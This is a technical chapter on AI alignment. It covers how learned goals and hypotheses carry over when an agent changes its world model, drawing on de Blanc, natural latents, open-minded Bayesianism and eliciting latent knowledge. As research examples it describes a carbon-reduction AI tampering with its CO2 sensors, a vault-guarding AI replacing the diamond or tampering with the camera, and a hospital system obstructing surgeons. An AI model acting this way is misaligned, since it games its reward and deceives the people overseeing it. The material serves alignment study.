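Every guarantee so far assumes that the learner keeps describing the world in the same terms. The papaya taster always describes papayas by colour and softness, and the agent that copies its mentor in similar states always measures similarity with the same list of numbers. But a capable learner may replace its description with a better one. Its hypotheses are then functions of states it no longer uses, so it needs some way to apply them to the new states.

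### When a goal loses its terms

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this situation an ontological crisis. The agent's ontology is its model of the environment, including the states and objects its designers used to specify its goal. When the agent replaces that model, the goal may not be well defined in the new one.

De Blanc gives the example of an agent that knows only classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in the model. The region is as warm as before, but the definition no longer refers to anything in the model.

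A goal can also refer to something that has no counterpart in the model the agent learns. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) gives the example of a utility function that is 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The agent has to find variables in its learned model that match John Smith and his health, and the model may not contain them.

*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman et al., 2023) describes a related problem called model splintering, which co-author Stuart Armstrong had written about earlier. The paper argues that, outside mathematics, concepts refer to collections of correlated features, and that a concept splinters when those features are no longer correlated. In its moral example, a police AI that learned the old definition of death, a stopped heart, would arrest heart transplant surgeons for the many "deaths" they cause.

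In the temperature example, only the agent's description changed. Heart surgery changed the world, and a model that recorded only heartbeats would then need a new feature, such as brain activity. The tank parable differs somewhat from both, because an American tank in sunshine is a new kind of case for the classifier, but the classifier's features are the same as before.

### A map from new states to old ones

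De Blanc's solution is to translate new states into old ones. If φ maps new states to old states and U gives the utility of every old state, the agent can evaluate a new state by applying φ and then U, written U∘φ. The map may be uncertain and spread one new state over several old ones, in which case the new state's utility is a weighted average of theirs.

To find φ, de Blanc considers models with a finite number of hidden states. For each action x, a matrix T^x gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, and another matrix A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The old and new models share the same actions and sensor readings. De Blanc also uses a second map, ψ, from old states to new ones. Together, the two maps should let either model stand in for the other:

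1. Translate a new state into old states with φ.
2. Use the old model to predict the result of action x.
3. Translate that prediction back into new states with ψ.
4. Compare it with the new model's own prediction for x.

De Blanc applies the same test in the other direction and uses a similar one to compare sensor readings. He measures each mismatch by relative entropy, adds up the mismatches, and has a computer search for the φ and ψ that minimize the total.

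In de Blanc's test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The table shows the best map from ten runs of the search. For comparison, it also includes a second goal, under which the four old cells are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3.

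| New cell | Old cell under φ | Utility if only the right end counts | Utility if old cells are worth 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

For the original goal, the translated utility agrees with common sense, and the agent should still go to the right end.

One published criticism is that the agent may not need to construct φ, because the evidence for a new theory often comes with a translation. Special relativity, for example, introduced new rules for combining velocities and explained how they relate to the old ones.

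A more serious criticism is that U∘φ can preserve the coarseness of the old model. Suppose an agent wants to get as far as possible along a line that it thought had ten positions, then discovers that each position is really ten smaller ones. If φ rounds down, new positions 40 to 49 are all worth 4, and the agent has no reason to move from 40 to 49. A map that spreads each new state over several old ones can soften the jumps in value between groups, but in the corridor the steps in the last column are still uneven (1, 0.5, 0.5 and 1). The critic proposes choosing a smooth or simple utility function whose average over each group of new positions equals the old value. The designers would then have to supply the preference for smoothness or simplicity, since the old goal doesn't contain it.

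De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and notes that it is intractable for large models. The method also leaves open what to do when the agent gets new sensors. The search for φ compares how states behave and what the agent would sense in them. This is a bigger limitation for reward learning, because people may care about a difference that has little effect on either. If φ doesn't preserve that difference, U∘φ won't reflect it.

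### When the old class still contains the reward

Suppose that φ assigns each new state to a single old state. Each old hypothesis h then becomes a lifted hypothesis h∘φ, which can score new states. Let r be the intended reward on the new states. The lifted class contains r exactly when two conditions hold:

- r gives the same value to all new states that φ merges, meaning those it sends to the same old state.
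- The function of old states that r defines in this way was in the old class, at least as far as the old states that φ reaches are concerned.

To prove this, we first assume that r = h∘φ for some old hypothesis h. Merged states then get the same value, because h depends only on the old state they share, and the function that r defines on old states is h. Conversely, if r gives merged states the same value, we can define h(φ(s)) = r(s) without contradiction, and r is a lifted hypothesis if this h was in the old class.

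Realizability can fail in two ways after a change of model. The intended reward may be a function of the old states but lie outside the hypothesis class, in which case a richer class of such functions would contain it. The intended reward may also not be a function of the old states at all, and then no class of such functions would contain it.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines a closely related concept, a linear ontology translation, for models that describe outcomes by lists of features. It is a linear map Ψ that converts one model's features into another's. If Ψ converts new features into old ones, every weighted sum of old features is also a weighted sum of new ones, so the new model can still express all the old hypotheses. But if Ψ discards temperature, none of those hypotheses gives the temperature feature any weight.

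Suppose φ maps two new states to the same old state, but their intended rewards differ by g. Any function of the old states, however complicated, gives both the same value v. The distances from v to the two intended rewards add up to at least g, so the error on at least one of the new states is g/2 or more.

Suppose the coffee robot's old model recorded only whether the mug passed close to a person. The robot then learns to work out the coffee's temperature from the time since a machine poured it, and adds temperature to its states.

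| New state | Old state | Intended rating | Best value for the old state | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from people, lukewarm | Far | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Far from people, scalding | Far | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Close to a person, lukewarm | Close | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| Close to a person, scalding | Close | 20 | 50 | 30 |

The two close states differ by 60 points, so every function of the old states is wrong by at least 30 points on one of the close states. The far states don't cause this error, because the owner doesn't care about temperature there.

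The error can have a similar floor even when φ merges no two states completely. In de Blanc's corridor, every lifted function gives the new middle cell roughly the average value of the cells on either side. If people want the agent to stand in the middle cell, so that it is worth 100 and every other cell is worth 0, the best lifted function is wrong by about 50 in at least one cell.

The floor also limits the agnostic enumeration algorithm. Its answers are guaranteed to be within 2D of the truth, where D is the best hypothesis's largest error. After the robot's change of model, D is at least 30, so the guarantee allows errors of 60 points on a 100-point scale. If the surviving hypotheses rate a close pass anywhere from 20 to 80, the learner answers 50 without making a query.

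If the learner still assumes that D is zero and the first close pass the owner rated involved lukewarm coffee, it will give every close pass 80, including those with scalding coffee.

The average error hardly shows the problem. If one close pass in 100 involves scalding coffee, the value that minimizes average squared error is 79.4. That value is wrong by only about 1.2 points on average, but by 59.4 points whenever the coffee is scalding.

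### Hypotheses about whole histories

All of this assumes that hypotheses are about states. The case for realizability surviving a new ontology is strongest when hypotheses are about the agent's entire history, as Cohen and Hutter's world models are, because changing how the agent explains its history doesn't change the history. For example, the coffee robot's history contained the time of pouring long before the robot used it to work out the temperature.

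Such an agent has nothing to translate when it moves from classical to quantum physics. Posterior weight shifts from one program to another, and both programs were in the class from the beginning. If the class contained the true environment before the shift, it still does afterwards.

The theorem about unprecedented events carries over too. Since an event E is a set of histories, "the robot carries scalding coffee close to a person" picks out the same histories whichever physics the agent believes. A program must still be able to recognise E within the class's limits on time and memory. For example, if a world model's total running time may grow as t³ over t steps, the check at step t may take time of the order of t². If E can be recognised within those limits, the theorem covers the agent's whole lifetime, however often its favoured explanation changes. Cohen and Hutter also show that, with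 the same probability, no plan that involves causing E has a positive worst-case value afterwards, so the agent has no reason to cause E as a means to something else.

The protection still doesn't cover harms that the robot's inputs don't record. A safe pass and a dangerous one can then have identical histories, and the g/2 floor applies to histories as it did to states. The history may determine other concepts that take too long to compute. For example, a record of everything a laboratory robot has mixed may determine whether the result is poisonous, but any program that computes this may exceed the class's limits.

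New sensors also cause a problem. Cohen and Hutter fix the set of possible observations at the start, and de Blanc also assumes it never changes. If the designers later give the robot a thermometer, its histories will contain entries that the old world models don't predict. Designers who expect such upgrades could include some blank inputs from the start, but they would have to guess how many.

**The cost in prior weight.** Cohen and Hutter's safety bound depends on the prior weight of μ_E, the false model in which E ends all reward. One way to write μ_E is to combine a program for the true environment μ, a translator from histories into the old ontology, and a test for E in the old ontology's terms. If the prior halves a model's weight for each extra bit, then roughly

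w(μ_E) ≈ w(μ) · 2^−(bits in the translator + bits in the test),

unless there is a shorter way to write it. The map that de Blanc set out to construct is now part of the length of a program.

Suppose a long period of mentoring has raised the weight of μ to 0.5, and the designers want at most a 1 per cent chance that the agent causes E. Let β be the agent's level of pessimism. With a test of 30 bits and no translator, 1 − β can be at most about 5 × 10^−12. If the test also needs a translator of 500 bits, the limit falls to about 10^−162. An agent that takes such unlikely models seriously would probably find a disaster in almost every plan and pass nearly every decision to its mentor.

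A history-based agent also has no particular reason to consult anyone when its ontology changes. If weight shifts from one program to another that predicts similar rewards, the shift may not trigger the agent's rule for asking the mentor, even when the new program contains distinctions that the designers would have wanted to discuss.

For Cohen and Hutter's agent, realizability means that the agent's model class contains the process that produces the reward signal. That signal may not track what the designers want rewarded. De Blanc considered basing an agent's goal entirely on its percepts, since a new ontology leaves the set of possible percepts unchanged. He rejected the idea because a reward signal "is only a proxy" for changes in the world.

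Franklin and colleagues give the example of an AI system whose designers want it to reduce carbon emissions and reward it for low readings from a network of CO2 sensors. The system might tamper with the sensors so that they read 350 parts per million when the air contains 450. In the true environment, as the theorems use the term, tampered sensors produce high rewards. The class can contain this environment, and therefore a model that predicts every reward correctly. Cohen and Hutter's performance theorem then guarantees that the agent will eventually do at least as well as its mentor by the sensors' readings, but not by the actual level of CO2 in the air. Pessimism may prevent the first act of tampering, if a program can recognise tampering from the history.

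A signal can also stop matching the concept without any tampering. Suppose a hospital's system receives a penalty whenever a monitor shows that a patient's heart has stopped. When surgeons begin performing heart transplants, each operation brings a penalty. The system's world model may predict these penalties perfectly, and the system would learn to obstruct the surgeons to avoid them.

### Concepts that different models share

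Another hope is that good models of the same world tend to contain the same concepts, so that the ones that matter can be translated. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem of this kind about two agents, Alice and Bob, who agree on the probabilities of everything they might observe in two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between the two parts by a hidden variable, or latent. For a change of ontology, Alice can represent the old model and Bob the new one. The theorem concerns when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses.

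The answer is that Alice's latent must meet two conditions:

- Mediation: once we know the latent, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. Bob's latent has to satisfy this condition too.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to determine the latent, and so is X₂ alone.

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. Temperature is approximately a natural latent for two separate chunks of gas in equilibrium. We can measure it from either chunk alone, and once we know it, learning the positions of the molecules in one chunk doesn't help us predict those in the other. An agent whose goal concerns the temperature of a gas could therefore keep that goal when it adopts a new model of physics, as long as the new model makes the same predictions about the chunks and explains what they have in common.

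The conditions are sufficient because Bob's latent must contain all the information that X₁ and X₂ share. Alice's latent can be worked out from either part, so it is shared information, and Bob's latent must determine it. The conditions are also necessary because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, as each trivially explains its own connection with the other. If Alice's latent is a function of every latent Bob might use, it must be a function of X₁ alone and of X₂ alone.

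Without redundancy, translation can fail even between two models that predict equally well. Suppose two warning lights are each on half the time and match on 90 per cent of days. Alice treats the first light as the underlying cause, and Bob treats the second that way. They make identical predictions about the lights, but any translation of Alice's variable into Bob's is wrong at least 10 per cent of the time.

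Exact natural latents are rare, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version of their theorem that allows for errors. If mediation fails by ε_m bits and redundancy by ε_r bits, Bob's latent leaves at most ε_m + 2ε_r bits of uncertainty about Alice's. In their example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often. One batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other, so the theorem guarantees that the coin's true bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority. With that much uncertainty, the best translation of a concept with two values can be wrong in up to 6 per cent of cases. The uncertainty in the coin example is concentrated in coins that are nearly fair, but for a concept like harm it could be concentrated in the cases where a mistake does most damage.

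*(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a later post from August 2025, considers whether a weaker form of redundancy is enough when the observations don't fully determine the latent. One reader gave the example of a room where the temperature affects both whether a mirror fogs up and whether someone has goose pimples. Once we know the state of the mirror, we learn almost nothing more about the temperature from the person's skin, though we still don't know it exactly. The post argues that there must then be a coarser variable that either observation approximately determines, such as whether the temperature is in the range where the mirror fogs. A step in the original proof was invalid, and a new proof followed in August 2026. The result guarantees only that the coarser variable carries over, so an old hypothesis that depends on the exact temperature may not.

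*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) studies whole models with hidden states, actions and outputs, much like de Blanc's. Without further restrictions, some simple processes have models that all make identical predictions, but none of these models is one that all the others can be mapped to, even approximately. Equal predictions alone therefore don't guarantee a good φ.

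The results are better for predictive models, whose hidden states carry no information about the future beyond what the history already gives. Here φ can map the new model's state after any history to the old model's state after the same history. Cifuentes proves that this works if the two models' predictions differ by at most ε after every possible history, where ε is less than half the smallest difference between any two old states' predictions. In one example the smallest difference is 1/6, so ε must be below 1/12.

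This result also limits the harm from merging states. Predictions from two merged states are each within ε of those from the same old state, so they differ from each other by at most 2ε. Suppose a rating from 0 to 100 depends only on what the agent will observe. With ε = 0.05, the expected ratings of merged states differ by at most 10 points under any fixed sequence of actions, and the g/2 floor is at most 5. If the rating depends on something the agent will never observe, the theorem gives no limit.

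Requiring predictions to agree after every history is demanding. Cifuentes describes two models whose overall predictions can be made as close as we like, yet every map between their states has an error of at least one half, because unlikely histories can lead to states that behave very differently. New theories in physics often differ from old ones mainly in unusual conditions, such as speeds near that of light, so they may well violate this requirement. Cifuentes also proves a result that doesn't need the requirement, for models whose states are vectors and whose updates are linear. If two such processes are similar enough, the smallest model of one maps onto the smallest model of the other with an error proportional to the difference between the processes.

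Wentworth and Lorell point to evidence that different networks develop similar internal representations. *Nature vs. Nurture* (2026) tested this by training linear adapters to translate between the representations of many image models, and found limits to their compatibility that reflected differences in architecture and training. Some of the agreement may also come from similar training data, which would make it weaker evidence about a system that learns from very different data.

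Even where natural latents exist, the theorem doesn't establish which variable in the new model corresponds to an old word. Wentworth and Lorell leave that task to the agents. Many things people care about may not be natural latents. A preference someone has never expressed, for example, may not leave a trace in each of two separate parts of the world.

The theorem also assumes that both models agree on how X₁ and X₂ are distributed. "Dead" once came close to meeting the redundancy condition for the heart and the brain, because checking either organ was usually enough to tell whether someone had died. Medicine then changed how often one organ stops working while the other continues, so models from before and after the change make different predictions, and the theorem doesn't apply to them.

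## Adding hypotheses and labels after the change

When the old hypotheses can't express what people want in a new world model, the learner can add new ones. This always works in a small world. For example, once the coffee robot records temperature as well as distance, it has only four states. If nothing else matters to the owner, the class of all functions of these states contains the intended reward, and four accurate ratings identify it. But each extra yes-or-no feature doubles the number of states, and in a class of all functions, the learner can't infer anything about one state from the rating of another. To need fewer ratings, the learner has to add a smaller set of hypotheses and decide how much weight to give them, and someone also has to provide the labels.

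### Making room for new hypotheses

A standard Bayesian learner can't add hypotheses later, because a hypothesis left out at the start stays at probability zero, as Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) point out in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*. In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony suggested that the learner work with the hypotheses people have seriously proposed so far, plus a catch-all hypothesis that none of them is true. A newly proposed hypothesis then gets its probability from the catch-all, a step the philosopher John Earman called "shaving off".

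A "none of the above" hypothesis gives no definite probability to any observation, so Bayes' rule can't update it in the usual way. Shimony advised against giving it a number. Error Statistics' *The “catch-all” factor* (2015) reprints an early argument about this between two statisticians. George Barnard insisted that hypotheses must be definite enough to yield probabilities for the data. Dennis Lindley replied that a posterior only compares the hypotheses suggested so far, and if somebody thinks of a brilliant new one, "well of course we bring it in".

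In *New Theory about Old Evidence*, Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) describe open-minded Bayesianism, a set of rules for adding a new hypothesis. In their example, a food inspector tests five dishes for salmonella. She assumes each dish has a 1 per cent chance of infection in a careful kitchen and a 20 per cent chance in a careless one. All five tests are positive, which favours "careless" by 3.2 million to one. She then wonders whether her test strips were contaminated, which would make every test positive. If she goes back and gives the three hypotheses equal prior probability, the contamination hypothesis ends up with a probability of 99.97 per cent. The ratio between the two older hypotheses is still 3.2 million to one.

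In *Reverse Bayesianism*, the economists Karni and Vierø (2013) derived the same rule about ratios from axioms of rational choice. When people become aware of new possibilities, the old possibilities lose probability to the new ones in proportion, so the ratios between the old ones stay the same. In one of the paper's examples, French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and nobody had considered that mosquitoes carrying yellow fever would breed in the bowls.

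The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility should get. In *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, Schipper (2025) also asks why anyone should keep the old ratios after discovering that the basis for them was incomplete. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson examine whether conservative updating extends to new concepts. According to a summary of a talk on their work at Stockholm University, they conclude that preserving ratios is "not generally fitting". They defend a more restricted principle.

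An invented example with the coffee robot shows how the rule can fail. The robot gives equal weight to two hypotheses, that its owner minds close passes and that the owner doesn't. After a close pass, the owner complains. The chance of a complaint was 90 per cent if the owner minds close passes and 10 per cent if not, so the odds become 9 to 1. The robot then learns to track temperature and works out that the coffee was scalding. The owner may not mind close passes but may mind scalding coffee at any distance. If that is true in half the cases where the owner doesn't mind close passes, and the chance of a complaint in that half was also 90 per cent, the overall chance of a complaint in those cases was 50 per cent. The odds should therefore be 9 to 5, but the rule keeps them at 9 to 1.

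The inspector doesn't have this problem, because each of her hypotheses already fixes the probability of every test result. The robot's hypotheses were vaguer, and their predictions changed once temperature was added to the model. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, argues that a theory should explain how the agent's awareness changes before explaining how its beliefs extend. For a learner with a new world model, the first step includes translating its old hypotheses into the new model's terms, which is the purpose of de Blanc's map φ.

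### Reserving 10 per cent

Suppose the robot has two hypotheses about close passes and has kept 10 per cent of the total weight in reserve for new ones. After it adds temperature to its model, someone proposes two more hypotheses. The first takes half the reserve and the second takes half of what remains, leaving 2.5 per cent for later proposals. The owner then rates some pairs of close passes, approving of the pass with lukewarm coffee in each pair and objecting to the one with scalding coffee. Under each hypothesis, any given label has a 10 per cent chance of contradicting it.

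| Hypothesis | Weight | Share among the four | After one pair | After three pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner approves of close passes | 54% | 55.4% | 39.9% | 1.4% |
| The owner objects to close passes | 36% | 36.9% | 26.6% | 1.0% |
| The owner objects only if the coffee is scalding | 5% | 5.1% | 33.3% | 97.6% |
| The owner objects only if the coffee is lukewarm | 2.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

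Earman worried that later proposals would start with ever smaller shares of the weight. This matters little when labels are informative. The 20th proposal would start with about one ten-millionth of the weight, but nine labelled pairs would raise that to 97 per cent if its rivals all fit as badly as the robot's two original hypotheses. The small share matters more to a pessimistic agent, which considers only the models in its top set. With β = 0.95, the set immediately includes the hypothesis about scalding coffee. It would include the 20th proposal before any labels arrive only if β were within about one ten-millionth of 1.

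The reserve has no effect until someone proposes a hypothesis. A pessimistic agent could treat it as a model that might predict anything, including disaster. Before the new proposals, any β above 0.9 would then put the reserve in the top set. Every plan would have a worst-case value of zero, so the agent would ask its mentor about everything. If the agent ignores the reserve, it acts as if it were certain that its class was complete.

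### When the guarantee begins

Sterkenburg and de Heide asked whether an open-minded learner converges on the truth once someone has proposed it. It does if no more hypotheses are added after that, because the learner is then an ordinary Bayesian with the truth in its class. The guarantee applies only once the learner has given the truth some weight.

For example, suppose the true theory enters Bengio and colleagues' guardrail at step 10,000 with a weight of 5 per cent. If nobody adds another theory and α is below 0.0005, there is at least a 99 per cent chance that the guardrail never underestimates the risk from that step on. The bound does not cover the first 9,999 steps. If the guardrail allowed an action with a 0.1 per cent chance of harm at each of those steps, about ten harmful events would be expected. The KWIK definition is stricter, because one wrong answer before the new hypotheses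 are added makes the whole run a failure.

A steady supply of false hypotheses can also undo the guarantee after it begins to hold. Suppose a coin is fair and the fair-coin hypothesis has 90 per cent of the prior weight. After ten tosses, someone proposes a hypothesis tailored to predict exactly the observed sequence, and it receives 5 per cent of the prior weight from the reserve. The fair-coin hypothesis gave that sequence a probability of 1/1,024, so the new hypothesis now has about 98 per cent of the posterior weight. If it gives heads a 90 per cent probability on the next toss, the learner gives heads about 89 per cent.

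The next few tosses may contradict this hypothesis, but by then someone may have proposed another. Halving the prior weight of each new hypothesis doesn't help, because waiting one more toss before adding it doubles its advantage in fit. Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that such a sequence of additions can prevent convergence forever, even though the true hypothesis keeps its prior weight. The martingale argument for the guardrail doesn't cover this case, because the true hypothesis loses posterior weight when another is added. If the new hypothesis is added after 20 tosses instead of ten, the posterior weight of the fair coin falls to about 0.002 per cent, and the guardrail may stop considering it.

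Sterkenburg and de Heide solve this by treating each new hypothesis as if it had predicted the past exactly as well as the learner did. The new hypothesis then starts with about 5 per cent of the weight, however closely someone has fitted it to old data. Once the true hypothesis has been proposed, the learner's predictions for the next observation converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. Whether its predictions about the whole future also converge is an open question.

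This solution discards good evidence as well as bad. The inspector's five positive tests would no longer support the hypothesis that the strips are contaminated, so its probability would stay at one third. She would need three more positive tests to be 98 per cent sure.

### Who can label the new cases

A robot that has settled on "close passes are fine" has no disagreement among its hypotheses to prompt a question until someone proposes the one about scalding coffee. It could ask whenever a new feature takes a value that no labelled case had, but a capable learner may add thousands of features, and most won't matter. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, the host Daniel Filan points out that the Bitcoin blockchain is longer almost every day than ever before. A learner that tracked its length would find almost every day's cases new. Armstrong replies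 that people readily see which features are irrelevant, and that without evidence to the contrary a learner should assume its values don't suddenly reverse. His answer seems right for the blockchain, but it depends on human judgement that the learner lacks.

Even if the learner asks, the person may not be able to judge the case. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan and chooses plans whose predicted video looks good to people. A complicated plan might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The prediction model may represent this tampering internally, since it has to predict the video correctly, but the video doesn't show the tampering.

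The designers therefore train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on simple cases that people can judge with confidence. Christiano and colleagues contrast two reporters that could result:

- The direct translator converts the prediction model's internal state into terms people use, and reports whether the diamond is there.
- The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the plan.

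As with the system that Friedl and colleagues studied, the direct translator and the human simulator both fit the training labels perfectly if the labels are all correct. If people make mistakes, the human simulator fits better. With ten mistakes in 1,000 labels, it can match all 1,000, while the direct translator matches only 990.

A KWIK learner's questions can make this worse. Suppose its version space contains both reporters and it encounters undetectable tampering. The reporters disagree, so the learner correctly abstains and asks a person. The person can't see the tampering in the video and wrongly answers that the diamond is there. The enumeration algorithm then removes the direct translator, the only correct hypothesis, and from then on the learner confidently gives the answer a person would give.

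Allowing people to answer "I can't tell" would keep both reporters in the version space, but the case would remain undecided. People would also have to recognise when they can't tell, and convincing tampering prevents this. Mentors who act instead of labelling have the same limitation.

### Whether finite labels can settle every extension

One response to Christiano and colleagues' report argues that no automatic method could safely extend human concepts from a finite set of easy labels. The argument runs as follows:

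1. Some question, such as whether the diamond is in the vault, has a true yes-or-no answer in every case under consideration.
2. People can recognise a set of easy cases and answer all of them correctly.
3. A trained prediction model computes something from which a simple function can read off correct answers to some harder cases.
4. The method is safe, so it never answers "yes" when the truth is "no".
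5. The method generalises, so it correctly answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.
6. The designers can add these new cases to the easy set, train another prediction model and repeat the process. If each round is safe, all the rounds together are safe too.
7. As long as a suitable prediction model exists at every stage, the process can come to rest only when it answers every case correctly.
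8. How a concept should extend to unfamiliar cases depends on what people value.
9. The original labels were answers to factual questions about easy cases, so they contained no information about those values.

The method would therefore have learned something about people's values that its data didn't contain. According to the response, such a method is probably impossible. The response doesn't include a formal proof or show that the repeated process would ever reach its end point.

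One objection to having the method stop when cases become too strange is that choosing where it should stop requires knowing what people want from the thing being judged. Suppose surgery turns a pet dog into its own mirror image. Every organ works, but the dog starves because its body can't use ordinary food. Someone who knew nothing about mirror-image molecules would call the dog healthy. A mirror-image diamond is as good as the original, so the method should stop at mirror images for dogs but not for diamonds.

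Commenters also objected that premises 1, 4 and 5 already supply the missing information, because they assume that a correct extension exists and the method can approach it safely. Another objection was that the set of cases seems to grow during the argument. It starts with clear cases, but the puzzle about values arises only if ambiguous cases are included too, and it was never plausible that a suitable prediction model would always exist for those. A third was that the answer doesn't need to cover every case. A planner could leave the status of a diamond that has been taken apart and reassembled as "ambiguous", and choose plans that keep the diamond clearly safe. The process might also stop at some intermediate set, such as the logical consequences of the training labels.

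The papaya rectangles support this last objection. A learner can safely answer "yes" inside the smallest rectangle around the known tasty papayas. Feeding these answers back as new labels doesn't change that rectangle, so the process stops after one round, and the learner needs no separate knowledge of when to stop. The extra information came from the assumption that the true set of tasty papayas is a rectangle. If the hypothesis class allowed any shape, the learner could safely label only the papayas already tasted.

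A finite set of labels can therefore settle many new cases, but the hypothesis class determines which ones. The repeated process goes further only if each new prediction model adds hypotheses that earlier rounds lacked, and somebody has to justify trusting them. Any small risk in each round would also accumulate.

### Fresh calibration data

Conformal prediction doesn't require a true hypothesis, so a change of world model doesn't by itself invalidate it. But its guarantee covers the labels people give, and those labels change when the concept changes.

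Suppose the coffee robot predicts a rating of 80 for every close pass, and 900 old ratings were all within 2 points of that. Then the owner gets burned and starts giving 20 to close passes with scalding coffee, which make up 30 per cent of all close passes. The old threshold still gives a range of 78 to 82, which would contain nearly all the ratings the owner used to give but contains only about 70 per cent of the new ones.

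Adding 99 new ratings to the 900 old ones doesn't solve the problem. About 30 of the 999 errors are close to 60 points, and the rest are 2 points or less. At the 95 per cent level, the threshold is the 950th smallest error, which is still at most 2 points, so coverage on new cases stays at about 70 per cent.

If the robot uses only the 99 new ratings, the threshold is the 95th smallest error, or about 60 points. The range then runs from about 20 to the top of the scale, and the 95 per cent guarantee holds again, even though the model still ignores temperature. The robot can narrow the range for lukewarm coffee back to about 78 to 82 by calibrating lukewarm and scalding coffee separately, which takes at least 19 new ratings of each. To narrow the range for scalding coffee, it would also have to learn a new prediction from other ratings, since a range centred on 80 must be wide to include 20.

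This makes recalibration simpler than restoring realizability, because nobody has to find the right hypothesis. But someone still has to notice that the concept has changed and decide which old labels to discard. The new guarantee also covers only what people say. In the vault example, new labels from people who watch the video would calibrate predictions of what viewers believe, so even a range with perfect coverage could be wrong about the diamond.

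### When no extension is uniquely right

The new cases so far have had right answers, even if nobody could see them. But in the AXRP interview, Armstrong argues that human values have no "true essence" to find. An old concept can have one clear successor or several. The old idea of temperature led both to the physicist's quantity and to the study of how hot or cold things feel, and neither is the only proper successor.

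Armstrong suggests combining the candidates conservatively in such cases, for instance by maximising log(R1) + log(R2). Suppose a system is trained on videos of happy people, and its training leaves open whether the reward is for happy people (R1) or for videos of them (R2). It has 100 units of resources, and each unit can make one person happy or produce ten videos.

| Units spent on people | Happy people (R1) | Videos (R2) | R1 + R2 | log(R1) + log(R2) |
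|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | −∞ |
| 10 | 10 | 900 | 910 | 9.1 |
| 50 | 50 | 500 | 550 | 10.1 |
| 90 | 90 | 100 | 190 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | −∞ |

An agent that maximised a simple sum of the two rewards would put all its resources into videos, because a unit produces more of them. Maximising the sum of logarithms (natural ones in the table) splits the resources equally, and would do so even if a unit produced a million videos, because multiplying a reward by a constant only adds a constant to its logarithm. An agent that maximised the smaller of the two rewards would use about 91 units on people here, but that figure changes with the number of videos a unit produces.

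The mix keeps every candidate from being ignored, but it wastes half the resources if only the people matter. If ten such candidates competed for the same resources, each would get a tenth. The mix also depends on where each reward's zero is set. If 1,000 videos already existed and counted towards R2, the best choice would be to spend all 100 units on people.

Armstrong calls the conservative mix a placeholder and accepts that it doesn't work for strictly opposed values. For example, if R2 = 100 − R1, the sum of logarithms is highest at R1 = 50, which is only the midpoint between the two goals. Armstrong gives a value that rewards extreme suffering as an example of one that is especially hard to combine with others.

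If several extensions are acceptable, "the truth is in the class" no longer has an obvious meaning. We could call a hypothesis true if it is right in every case that has a right answer. Before ventilators, "the heart has stopped" and "the brain has stopped" might both have met this standard as definitions of death. A KWIK learner with both in its class would ask about the first patient on a ventilator, and the answer would rule out one definition. If doctors then decided a similar case the other way, that answer would rule out the other definition, leaving the version space empty even though nobody had made a factual mistake.

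To contain a correct hypothesis whatever is decided, the class would need a separate hypothesis for each combination of decisions. Ten independent yes-or-no cases would require 1,024 hypotheses, and the learner would have to ask about all ten because the decision in one case wouldn't determine any other.

A conservative mix avoids these questions by keeping all the candidates, but its class must include every extension that people would want to protect, not just one right hypothesis. The mix may leave nothing for any extension left out of the class.
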